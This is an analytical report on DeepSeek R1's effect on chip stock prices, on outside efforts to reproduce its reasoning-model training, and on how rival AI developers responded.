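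Published estimates for other companies' models also count only computing costs. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites Stanford AI Index estimates of $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Llama 3.1-405B and $192 million for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. V3 cost between a fourteenth and a thirty-fourth as much. Some of that gap reflects general progress, since all three models were older than V3. None of the three was a reasoning model, so the comparison doesn't show how R1's cost compared with o1's.

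DeepSeek's API price for R1 was less than 4% of OpenAI's price for o1, but Epoch AI thought most of the difference came from profit margins. It estimated that DeepSeek was selling R1 at close to cost while OpenAI was charging a large markup. On that estimate, anyone who inferred from the price gap that R1 needed few chips would have greatly overestimated its efficiency.

### What happened to share prices

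| Share or index | Change on 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% |
| SOX, an index of chip companies | −9.1% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | +0.7% |
| Meta | +1.9% |
| Apple | +3.3% |

Most of these figures come from Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank. *AI Stock Rout* (Hansen and Alpert, 2025) reports the rise in Apple's shares, and the Milwaukee Independent reports that the Dow and most US stocks rose that day.

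Accounts of Nvidia's loss in market value range from $560 billion to $600 billion. The best figure is Bloomberg's $589 billion, which *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) cites. The often-quoted "almost $600 billion" is probably the same number rounded up.

Shares in other chip companies, including Broadcom, AMD and Micron, also fell sharply. Some electricity companies fell further than Nvidia. Hansen and Alpert reported falls of 28% for Vistra and 21% for Constellation Energy. Both had risen because investors expected data centres to need enormous amounts of power.

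By the next afternoon, people on Wall Street were calling the reaction "overdone" (Confino, 2025, *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*). Nvidia's shares regained part of the loss that day. A year later, according to the financial research site Fintool, they stood at $188.52, 58% above their low after the DeepSeek news. That is roughly 30% above the price before the fall.

### Cheaper training and the demand for chips

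The usual explanation for the fall is that investors began to expect lower profits from the companies that supplied AI developers. In January 2025, investors had priced Nvidia's shares on the expectation that developers would keep buying more and more of its chips. DeepSeek then appeared to have matched a leading model with far fewer and less advanced chips, and it had published its methods, so others could copy them. If every developer needed fewer chips for the same result, forecasts of Nvidia's sales were too high, and so were forecasts for the companies that supplied its customers with power.

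The share-price moves fit this account well. Shares in companies selling chips and electricity fell most, while Meta and Apple, which stood to gain from cheaper AI, rose. The account also fits Nvidia's fall of only 4.6% in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 at close to the leading models' prices.

Using fewer chips per model does not necessarily reduce total demand for chips. Total demand is the amount of AI work people want done, multiplied by the chips needed for each unit of work. If the chips needed per unit fall to a tenth, total demand falls only if the amount of work grows less than tenfold. Economists use the term Jevons paradox for cases where a resource becomes cheaper to use and people use more of it in total.

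From the start, some analysts expected demand to hold up. Brian Colello of the investment research firm Morningstar told Hansen and Alpert that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply and that buyers would keep taking all they could get. He left his estimate of Nvidia's fair value at $130 a share. The price had dropped from a little over $140 on Friday to just under $120 on Monday, so he evidently thought the shares had gone from overpriced to underpriced.

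Anyone who sold Nvidia shares in January 2025 because they expected its sales to shrink was wrong about at least the next 15 months. According to Taboga, Nvidia's revenue for the three months to April 2026 was $82 billion, up from $44 billion a year earlier. Fintool reported early in 2026 that analysts expected Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to make about $475 billion of capital investments that year, much of it in data centres.

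Use of AI also grew quickly. Taboga estimated weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models:

| Week beginning | Tokens processed | Share of four US companies' closed models |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58 trillion | 23% |

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI lost most of their share of this traffic, yet the use of their closed models still grew nearly fortyfold.

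The numbers don't establish that this was the Jevons paradox in practice, as Taboga called it. Usage and chip sales rose after AI became cheaper, but both might have risen anyway. OpenRouter's growth as a business accounts for some of the traffic. Reasoning models and AI agents also use many more tokens per task than earlier chatbots, so demand for chips could have grown even if people had not used AI for more tasks. R1 contributed to this by popularizing reasoning models, which use more computation on every answer.

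The investors who sold Nvidia shares may have acted reasonably, even though the company's sales later rose. If investors saw a one-in-three chance that DeepSeek's methods would halve Nvidia's future profits, and a two-in-three chance that profits would be unaffected, a fall of about 17% was the right response.

### Why the fall came a week after the release

By 27 January, V3's training cost had been public for a month and R1 for a week. In a well-functioning market, traders should act on important public information within minutes or hours.

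The month between DeepSeek's December cost figure and the stock-market fall is easier to explain than the week between R1's release and the fall. In December, DeepSeek had shown only that it could train a good general model cheaply. R1 showed that a model built on that base could compete with o1, which made the earlier figure much more alarming for chip companies. US markets were closed for a public holiday on 20 January, so investors could first trade on both results on Tuesday 21 January. The market fell on the fifth trading day, counting from that Tuesday.

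The market may not have fallen until 27 January because investors needed time to understand R1. According to the newsletter AI Street, AI specialists were explaining R1's importance on 21 January, but investors took notice a few days later, when a former hedge fund analyst published a blog post called "The Short Case for Nvidia Stock". The post explained the technology in terms investors could use.

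Discussion on the social network Bluesky followed a similar pattern. Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, counted posts about DeepSeek in 17 communities. Groups close to the subject, such as AI researchers and computer scientists, began posting slightly more about DeepSeek soon after 20 January. Groups further from the subject posted almost nothing about it until 27 January.

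The app's rise to the top of the American download chart on Sunday 26 January may also have contributed to the fall. The ranking contained no new information about training costs, but it gave investors a simple sign that DeepSeek mattered just before markets opened. Its effect is hard to separate from that of press coverage, because journalists were reporting the chart position. Huynh and colleagues estimated how much likelier users who followed nobody already discussing DeepSeek were to start discussing it on 27 January than in a quiet period. The increase was 19-fold for AI researchers and 342-fold for economists. People outside the field evidently heard about DeepSeek mostly from the news, but by then the news included the fall itself.

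Unrelated news is the least convincing explanation for the fall. Companies were reporting their quarterly results, which Taboga warns could have made the price moves larger or smaller. Investors were also worried about tariffs. But bad economic news should have hurt most companies, and most American shares rose on 27 January.

Most likely, investors were slow to understand the release and then suddenly paid attention to it. Specialists knew the facts by 21 January, but a fund manager who believed them had little reason to sell until other investors seemed likely to do the same. The blog post, the chart and the headlines made that likely when they all appeared within a few days.

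Better evidence could separate these causes. Minute-by-minute prices, including those from Asian markets and overnight trading, would show whether selling began after the blog post, after the app reached first place or after particular news stories. Trading records would show whether professional investors sold before the public did. The days after V3's release are also a useful comparison because the cost figure was public but the app did not yet exist. A noticeable fall in chip shares then would suggest that some investors had understood the figure without the headlines.

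### What event studies found

Share prices move every day for many reasons, so a raw fall can't measure the effect of one piece of news. In an event study, researchers estimate how a share would have moved without the news and subtract that from what it did. The simplest version takes a period before the event and fits a line to each share's daily returns:

expected return = α + β × market return

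Here β measures how strongly the share usually follows the market, and α is its average return when the market doesn't move. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

Suppose a share has an α of zero and a β of 1.5. If the market falls by 1.5%, the share's expected return is −2.25%. If the share actually falls by 17%, its abnormal return is −14.75%. Taboga reports figures without this adjustment and presents them as descriptions, not as estimates of what DeepSeek caused.

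Zhao's preliminary working paper, the most informative of these studies, looked mainly at companies that might use generative AI instead of selling it. It covered 3,474 US firms, excluding AI developers and makers of computers and chips. Zhao classed a firm as highly exposed if its investor calls in 2023 and 2024 mentioned generative AI at least once, which was true of 733 firms. Zhao also adjusted for the performance of small companies and of companies with low share prices relative to their assets.

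From 21 to 28 January, the highly exposed firms had cumulative abnormal returns about 1.2% higher, on average, than less exposed firms in the same industry. The advantage did not reverse over the following month. Zhao argues that investors expected the highly exposed firms to benefit from a cheap model that they could run privately.

In a further test, the effect was concentrated in business and personal services, a category that includes many software companies. In all other industries, exposed firms did only 0.2% better, a difference indistinguishable from zero, so the result is much stronger evidence about software than about the wider economy.

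Zhao also multiplied the 1.2% by the exposed firms' combined value of $16.7 trillion and got a gain of about $200 billion. This is probably too high, because large firms account for most of that value, and the estimate for firms above the median size was only 0.7% and not clearly different from zero.

AI developers and hardware companies had an average cumulative abnormal return of −4.6%. This average weights all 217 firms equally, so Nvidia counts no more than a small component maker.

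#### Choosing 20 or 27 January

The event date matters more than any detail of the model. A study that looks only one trading day either side of 20 January stops on 21 January, four trading days before Nvidia's fall. Its results could easily suggest that investors didn't care about R1. Alkhairi, Yulia and colleagues (2026) used 20 January in a study of the Nasdaq 100 and pointed out another difficulty with that date, since Donald Trump became president the same day.

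Zhao avoided the first problem by using a window long enough to include both dates. With a window of only 24 to 28 January, the advantage of exposed firms shrank from 1.2% to 0.7%, so roughly 0.5 percentage points came from 21 to 23 January, before the public had noticed DeepSeek. Informed investors may have been buying early. But the new administration also announced a large investment in AI infrastructure that week, which was good news for AI companies, and the longer window can't separate the effect of that announcement from the effect of R1.

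Researchers who centre a study on 27 January because prices fell that day are certain to find a fall. They need a reason from outside the stock market for choosing the date, such as the app reaching first place the day before. Even then, they would be measuring a reaction to DeepSeek's fame as much as to its technology.

#### Chinese shares

Zhao repeated the analysis on 4,600 Chinese companies and found that highly exposed firms did 2.1% better than others, a larger difference than in the United States. Li, in *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch*, studied 152 Chinese AI companies and took 20 January as the event date. Li's results depend heavily on the window and on whether the market is represented by the CSI 300, which tracks large companies, or the CSI 1000, which tracks smaller ones.

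| Trading days around 20 January | Measured against CSI 300 | Measured against CSI 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to +1 | −1.8% | −2.1% |
| −5 to +5 | −0.1% | −3.0% |
| 0 to +10 | +5.9% | +1.1% |
| 0 to +20 | +3.6% | −4.2% |
| −10 to +10 | +4.6% | −3.2% |

Li concluded that changing the index did not change the direction of the results, but the last two rows do change sign. Li also counted each company once for every day in the window, which turned 152 companies into 1,672 observations over 11 days and made the results look far more certain than they were. When each company is counted only once, the 5.9% gain is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence for it is weaker.

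The calendar probably explains some of the variation. Chinese exchanges closed for the Lunar New Year from 28 January to 4 February, so a window of five trading days after the release ends on 27 January, the day Nvidia fell. A ten-day window includes the first week of trading after the holiday, when Chinese investors could act on DeepSeek's worldwide fame. With 27 January as the event date, the rise that week would have come almost immediately after the event.

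Shares in companies that supply computing power, such as makers of chips and servers, fell in the United States, but Li found that in China they gained 15.1% over the ten days after the release, against 4.9% for companies that build AI applications. Investors may have expected a successful Chinese developer to buy more Chinese hardware, whatever happened to Nvidia. The size of the gain is doubtful because, over 20 days, Li's figures for the two groups fit the overall average only if the 15 companies that belonged to both lost about 27%.

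## Attempts to reproduce R1 and what they found

Investors sold chip shares in January 2025 partly because they expected other developers to copy DeepSeek's methods. Outside researchers began trying within days of R1's release. People called nearly all of this work "reproduction", but it took three forms, which test different claims:

- Running or modifying the published weights can confirm that the models score what DeepSeek reported. It can't confirm how DeepSeek made them.
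- Training another model on R1's reasoning traces can confirm that the traces pass on reasoning ability. It can't show where R1 got that ability.
- Repeating the reinforcement learning on a base model tests DeepSeek's central claim, that rewards for correct answers are enough to teach a model to reason at length.

### Running and modifying the published weights

By 17 September 2025, people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, according to Scientific American. It was then the most popular open-weights model on the platform. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model, though, because one team can download the files repeatedly and one hosting company can serve thousands of people from a single copy.

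Hugging Face's *Open R1*, the public log of a project to reproduce R1, compares DeepSeek's reported scores for its six distilled models with the scores Hugging Face's engineers got when they ran the same models.

| Distilled model | AIME 2024, DeepSeek | AIME 2024, Hugging Face | GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek | GPQA Diamond, Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 30.7% | 33.8% | 35.8% |
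| Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 50.8% | 49.1% | 50.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 65.9% | 59.1% | 61.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 69.7% | 62.1% | 63.1% |
| Llama 8B | 50.4% | 43.9% | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Llama 70B | 70.0% | 63.0% | 65.2% | 67.4% |

(The log gives 41.7% as DeepSeek's AIME score for the smaller Llama model, but DeepSeek's paper has 50.4%.)

Hugging Face's engineers got lower scores than DeepSeek on AIME for five of the six models, and higher scores on GPQA Diamond for five of the six. On two other benchmarks, their scores were within about two points of DeepSeek's. The released models therefore perform roughly as DeepSeek reported. Hugging Face thought the remaining differences probably came from how many answers each side had sampled per question, which DeepSeek had not specified for each benchmark.

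Other teams trained the distilled models further. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, May 2025) surveyed this work. One derivative, DeepScaleR, started from DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Its developers applied GRPO, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method, to about 40,000 competition problems and raised the limit on answer length in steps from 8,000 to 24,000 tokens. The model's AIME score rose from 28.9% to 43.1%, about the level of OpenAI's o1-preview.

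Skywork-OR1 did the same with the distilled 32-billion-parameter model and raised its score from 72.6% to 79.7%. The full R1, about twenty times larger, scored 79.8%. These results support DeepSeek's remark that reinforcement learning after distillation brings further gains, at least in mathematics.

### Training other models on R1's traces

DeepSeek did not release the 800,000 examples it had used for distillation, so other teams used R1 to generate new ones. Hugging Face began its Open R1 project in late January 2025. It planned to recreate the distilled models, then R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and finally the full training process that turns a base model into a reasoning model.

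Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), an update from 10 February, describes the project's first large dataset, OpenR1-Math-220k. The team used 512 of Nvidia's H100 chips to have R1 write at least two solutions to each of 400,000 mathematics problems. Better software raised the output from 15 to 25 solutions per chip per hour, or about 300,000 a day across all the chips. A program compared the final answers with the known ones and found at least one correct solution for 55% of the problems. The team also had a Llama model recheck some of the rejected solutions, in case the program had misread a correct answer, which recovered another 28,000 problems.

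The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 94,000 of the problems and reported that it matched DeepSeek's distilled model of that size. The two models tied on the 2025 AIME and were a point apart on MATH-500, but on the 2024 AIME the new model scored 36.7% and DeepSeek's 43.3%. That gap is two problems out of 30, so the claim was reasonable, if imprecise. AIME scores from a single attempt are very noisy. The same DeepSeek model scored 50.8% on the 2024 AIME in Hugging Face's later test, which averaged 64 attempts per problem.

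In May, Hugging Face's team trained another model on 350,000 traces covering mathematics, code and science. It scored slightly higher than DeepSeek's model on three of four benchmarks but lower on MATH-500 (89.0% against 93.5%). Hugging Face then declared the first part of its plan complete, but a year later it had still not marked any other part as finished in the log.

Several teams found that far fewer examples could work. The figures below come from Zhang and colleagues and are all for Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion parameters.

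| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AM | 1,400,000 | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek's own | 800,000 | 72.6% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 68.0% |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 16,700 | 63.3% |
| s1K-1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% |

The comparison favors the smaller sets because their developers started from a version of Qwen2.5 that already followed instructions, while DeepSeek and AM's developers started from the base model. LIMO also includes solutions by people and by other models. Even so, training on about a thousand carefully chosen examples was enough for a model to solve more than half of the problems. LIMO's developers suggested that the model had learned the mathematics in its original training and needed only a few good demonstrations of how to use it.

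MATH-500 scores are less trustworthy than AIME scores. The Light-R1 paper, which describes another dataset, found that some MATH-500 questions had leaked into several open training sets, including OpenThoughts and Open-R1. Of the outside teams in this part of the survey, only the Light-R1 and LIMO teams reported checking properly for such overlap.

### Repeating the reinforcement learning

The best-known attempts to repeat R1-Zero's training started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models. The last row shows DeepSeek's own experiment on a Qwen model, for comparison.

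| Project | Made public | Base model | Training questions | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | By early February 2025 | Qwen2.5-3B | Countdown puzzles | – |
| SimpleRL | Early 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8,000 in mathematics | 36.7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | By March 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B | 129,000, mostly mathematics | 48.1% |
| DAPO | March 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 in mathematics | 50.0% |
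| DeepSeek's experiment | January 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B | Mathematics, code and science | 47.0% |

#### TinyZero

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained TinyZero to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, such as making 24 from 2, 3 and 4 (2 × 3 × 4). A program can check any answer instantly. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model learned to correct itself as it searched and that the computing cost less than $30.

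The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* reported that the team claimed to have reproduced DeepSeek's "viral AI chatbot". Jiayi Pan, who led the work, had claimed only to have reproduced R1-Zero "in the CountDown game". For $30, the team got a small model that was good at one puzzle. The result still suggested that the basic effect did not depend on DeepSeek's data, its base model or a large budget.

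#### SimpleRL

A group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology trained models on mathematics instead of puzzles. After its first SimpleRL model, it repeated the training on ten base models, using the same settings and about 8,000 problems for each, and rewarding only correct answers. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported gains for all ten in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. The table shows seven of the models, with AIME scores averaged over 32 attempts.

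| Base model | Average of six benchmarks | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-v0.1-7B | 5.3% → 18.6% | 0.0% → 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% → 22.0% | 0.2% → 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3% → 29.2% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3% → 55.2% | 0.3% → 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2% → 59.5% | 8.6% → 24.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6% → 49.6% | 0.5% → 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9% → 61.9% | 4.5% → 27.2% |

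These results help explain why DeepSeek's early attempts with small models had failed. On AIME, the small Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing, as DeepSeek had found, but the Qwen models of about the same size gained 15 points. What a base model has already learned evidently matters at least as much as its size. Zeng and colleagues pointed out that Alibaba had used a lot of AI-generated text to train Qwen2.5.

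The group also found that when it gave the older Mistral model hard problems, the model almost never earned a reward, and its answers grew longer without improving. Penalising answers in the wrong format made Llama's training collapse, because a base model that can't yet follow instructions loses credit for correct answers. Training a model on short written solutions before reinforcement learning raised its scores at first but lowered its final scores. DeepSeek began R1's training with examples of long reasoning, so this result doesn't contradict its method.

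#### Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO

The Chinese company StepFun trained Open-Reasoner-Zero with PPO rather than GRPO, the newer method meant to simplify it. StepFun also dropped the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its reference copy. Training ran for 1,100 steps on the full set of questions and then continued on the 13,000 that were hardest for the model. The result was slightly better than DeepSeek's on the same base model, so neither GRPO nor the penalty was essential.

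ByteDance's researchers used GRPO as the basis for DAPO but had to fix problems with it. During training, the model's answers to a question became nearly identical, so they let unlikely words gain probability faster. They also skipped questions on which all the answers got the same result, since the model learns nothing from those under GRPO. Finally, they rewrote the questions so that every answer was a whole number, which made errors by the checking program less likely.

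DeepSeek had concluded that small models do better with distillation than with reinforcement learning, because its distilled model scored 72.6% and its reinforcement learning run scored 47.0%. Within about four months, other researchers had cut that 26-point gap to 12 points with a later method, VAPO, which raised the reinforcement learning score on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, to 60.4%, according to Zhang and colleagues. Xiaomi's MiMo-7B scored 56.4% after reinforcement learning alone, slightly more than DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, although Xiaomi started from its own base model. DeepSeek's conclusion still holds for Qwen2.5-32B, but the difference is smaller than its single run suggested.

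### Whether anyone repeated the training at R1's scale

None of the replication projects that Zhang and colleagues surveyed repeated R1's full training. The projects repeated the reinforcement learning on models with at most 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of the 671 billion in R1's base model, V3-Base. DeepSeek had published V3-Base's weights, so outsiders could have started from the same model, but they couldn't repeat the training exactly because they didn't have DeepSeek's training questions or examples.

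The nearest equivalent at this scale came in July 2026. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a trillion-parameter base model, using 320 Nvidia H200 chips. The work came mainly from Renmin University and Ant Group. Several settings matched DeepSeek's, including 16 answers per question and a new reference copy of the model every 400 steps.

After the first stage, the model scored 89.1% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. It scored 84.2% on the 2026 AIME, whose problems are much less likely to have been in its training data. A 104-billion-parameter model trained the same way scored 71.2% on the 2024 problems.

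This is strong evidence that R1-Zero's result did not depend on DeepSeek's own data. But the team tested only mathematics, used a newer base model and changed the algorithm, so it confirmed the general method without verifying DeepSeek's particular run. The team also did not attempt the later stages that turned R1 into a general assistant.

### Corrections to DeepSeek's account

#### A length bias in GRPO

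In 2025, researchers at Sea AI Lab published *Understanding R1-Zero-like Training*, an influential criticism of GRPO. According to the paper, the usual version of GRPO divides each answer's effect on the model by the answer's length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, each token in the short answer gets a push of −0.01 and each token in the long one only −0.001. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and it favours short answers among the right ones.

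DeepSeek had taken the growing length of R1-Zero's answers as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer. If the criticism is right, some of that growth was a side effect of the formula.

The researchers found a related problem with dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. Measured by the total size of its advantages, a question the model gets right once in 16 tries has about half the influence of one it gets right eight times. Without the division, it would have about a quarter. The researchers removed both divisions and trained a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 43.3% on AIME.

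Removing the length division can cause the opposite problem. When Tang and colleagues removed it in their first stage, giving every token equal weight, the answers became so long and repetitive that training grew unstable. They had the model produce shorter solutions, retrained the base model on those, and restored the length division for the next stage. In an experiment on their smaller model, training also collapsed without the KL penalty, though StepFun and ByteDance had done well without it. Whether these changes help seems to depend on the model, the software and the stage of training, so no single version should be treated as the corrected GRPO.

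#### Reflection before reinforcement learning

The Sea AI Lab researchers also found it easy to prompt base models to reflect on their own answers. According to Hugging Face, they thought the "aha moment" might owe more to the base model than to the reinforcement learning.

Zeng and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o look for checking, backtracking and similar behaviour in the models' answers. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B often showed such behaviour before reinforcement learning, and training changed the rate very little. In Mistral-Small-24B, checking and backtracking rose from almost none of the answers to about half. Checking also increased three- to fourfold in the small Llama and DeepSeek models. So the criticism is right about the models that most teams used, but reinforcement learning can make a very rare behaviour common. DeepSeek later gave a similar account of R1-Zero.

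The group also warned that neither long answers nor words such as "wait" are reliable signs of reflection. Its weakest model produced longer and longer answers that were partly gibberish in several languages. DeepSeek's later evidence for reflection in R1-Zero relied heavily on counts of such words.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Reinforcement learning could raise a model's score by teaching it to solve new problems, or by making it more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then:

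pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Here is an invented example with two problems.

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one attempt | 20% | 90% |
| Problem B, one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 11% | 45% |
| Average pass@100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is four times as good on a single attempt. But given 100 attempts, the base model almost always solves A and usually solves B, which the trained model can no longer solve. A 2025 study by Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. Training improved the first attempt but could reduce the range of problems solved in many attempts. When DeepSeek's researchers introduced GRPO in 2024, they had suggested that the method mostly moved good answers up the model's existing ranking.

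Zeng and colleagues got a different result with Mistral-Small-24B, where the trained model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base model at every number of attempts per problem up to 128. This counts against the idea that training only reorders a short list of likely answers. It is weaker evidence that training added new ability, because they tested one model on two small sets of competition problems and the base model might have caught up with thousands of attempts.

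In January 2026, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, gave a theoretical argument for a limit. They treated the training on each question as a competition between right and wrong kinds of answer. If p is now the share of wrong answers and η the learning rate, GRPO with a perfect checker changes p at the rate:

dp/dt = −η [p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

When every answer is wrong, p is 1 and the rate is zero. Training has no correct answer to reinforce, so the model does not improve on that question.

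The argument is sound for a single question. But a language model uses the same weights for every question, so a technique it learns on one problem may help it solve another for the first time, and the equation leaves this out. In practice, the more important limit is that correct answers to hard problems are rare. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has only a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once in a group of 16.

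Tang and colleagues proposed that both sides were partly right. They reported that training first widened the range of problems their trillion-parameter model could solve, and that most of the training then went into making it more reliable within that range. They described the first phase as unlocking "dormant pathways", which implies that the base model already contained much of what it needed.

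Sagtani and Garg (2026) tested what reinforcement learning adds once a model has learned from good examples in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to diagnose faults in AI training jobs. Training on written examples raised its score from 30.9% to 82.8%. Reinforcement learning then added 0.22 points, which could be due to chance, and 0.33 points on a separate set of altered tasks. After learning from the examples, the model tended to make the same mistake on every attempt, so GRPO had few differences between answers to learn from.

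This was a very small test, with 60 training steps and perfect examples, and it cost $8.69 in computing. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. DeepScaleR and Skywork-OR1 gained 14 and 7 points on AIME from reinforcement learning after distillation, so the near-zero result isn't general. Ji and colleagues found in their experiments that reinforcement learning worked best on problems that the model solved on some attempts and failed on others, which likely explains such differences.

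There is strong evidence that reinforcement learning makes models more reliable, but much weaker evidence that it teaches them to solve problems the base model never could. The distinction matters less to most users than to researchers, because most users ask a question once and couldn't pick out the one correct answer if the model gave them a hundred.

### How much the release sped up this work

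Open research on reasoning models grew quickly after R1's release on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face released its first training code on 2 February, and by 10 February there were at least five open datasets of reasoning traces. By May, Zhang and colleagues could compare 15 models that outside teams had trained with reinforcement learning, as well as 16 datasets for such training. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that almost all of the year's reinforcement learning work on language models "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another".

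Much of this would have happened without R1, because an open account of how to train a reasoning model was about to appear anyway. OpenAI had shown in September 2024 that long reasoning worked, and GRPO and the Qwen2.5 models were already public. In November 2024, researchers working on Tülu 3, an open family of models, had combined training on examples with reinforcement learning from checkable rewards. In January 2025, Moonshot AI also described successful reinforcement learning for its Kimi k1.5 model, using a different algorithm.

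TinyZero suggests that R1's release made a difference. The project needed a small public model, an old algorithm, a number puzzle and $30, all of which researchers had in 2024. But they lacked a good reason to believe that such a simple reward would work. DeepSeek's paper gave them one, and it also reported that more complicated methods had failed.

R1's traces probably saved less time than its recipe did, because researchers already had other visible reasoning to copy. The s1K team first built its 1,000 examples with traces from Google's Gemini, then replaced those traces with R1's. R1 did make large-scale work much easier, because its licence let anyone with enough chips generate hundreds of thousands of good traces. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) argued that this turned reasoning into something companies could download and adapt without training a large model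 themselves. Hugging Face benefits from enthusiasm for open models, but the dataset it finished three weeks after R1's release supports the point.

R1 probably brought open work on reasoning models forward by several months. A gain of years is unlikely because Moonshot AI and others were already close.

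## How other developers responded and how later open models were received

Within weeks of R1's release, people were describing almost every move by a rival AI company as a response to DeepSeek. Companies plan releases months ahead, so timing alone is weak evidence that a move was a response. What a company had announced before 20 January and how it later explained its decision are better evidence.

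| Decision | Date | Announced before 20 January 2025? | R1's likely part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | Yes, for the end of January | Little or none |
| OpenAI gives free users o3-mini | Announced 23 January 2025 | No | Probably large |
| Baidu opens the weights of Ernie 4.5 | Announced February, released 30 June 2025 | No | Large, by Baidu's own account |
| Moonshot AI opens the weights of Kimi K2 | July 2025 | No | Probably some |
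| OpenAI opens the weights of gpt-oss | 5 August 2025 | No | Probably large, among other causes |

### OpenAI's o3-mini and gpt-oss

OpenAI previewed o3-mini on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 came out, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said then that the model would arrive around the end of January. On 17 January he wrote that OpenAI had finished a version and would release it in about two weeks, which it did. OpenAI had announced this schedule before R1 came out, so R1 can't have caused the release.

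However, R1 may well have changed the terms on which OpenAI released o3-mini. On 23 January, Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get the model. OpenAI had never offered them a reasoning model, and DeepSeek had been offering a comparable one free for three days. Altman did not give R1 as the reason, and OpenAI could have made the decision privately before R1's release. In February, OpenAI began showing more of o3-mini's reasoning.

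On 27 January, Altman called R1 impressive, particularly for its price, and wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. The full o3 does not seem to have been one of them. In December he had said it would follow shortly after o3-mini, but it did not come out until 16 April.

Before R1, OpenAI had announced no plan to publish a model like gpt-oss, and it had not released the weights of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019. On 31 January 2025, answering questions on Reddit, Altman said he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that some colleagues disagreed and that this was not OpenAI's highest priority. Two months later, he announced an open-weights reasoning model, saying OpenAI had been thinking about one for a long time and that it now felt important.

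OpenAI then postponed the release twice. In July, Altman said the model needed more safety tests because nobody could pull the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models on 5 August, along with safety results. These included tests of a version of the larger model that OpenAI had trained to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. DeepSeek took almost eight months after releasing R1 to publish safety results for it.

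Gordon (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* that OpenAI "was pushed" into releasing gpt-oss. That is probably right, since Altman first called the old policy a mistake eleven days after R1's release, when DeepSeek was receiving heavy news coverage. But several other Chinese companies had also published strong models by August. Hugging Face found that Western organisations often wanted a model from outside China for their commercial products, which gave OpenAI a market. R1 may have prompted OpenAI to change its mind, and the models that followed made it harder to drop the plan.

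### The turn to open weights in China

Before R1, most Chinese AI companies kept their best models closed, according to Hugging Face's review of the year after R1's release. Baidu went from no releases on the platform in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025. ByteDance and Tencent increased theirs eight- to ninefold. Among models less than a year old, those from China had more downloads than those from any other country, including the United States.

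Baidu is the clearest case of a company changing course because of DeepSeek. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had argued for closed models in 2024. In February 2025, Baidu announced it would open Ernie 4.5, and Li told investors the company had learned from DeepSeek that opening its best models could greatly help adoption.

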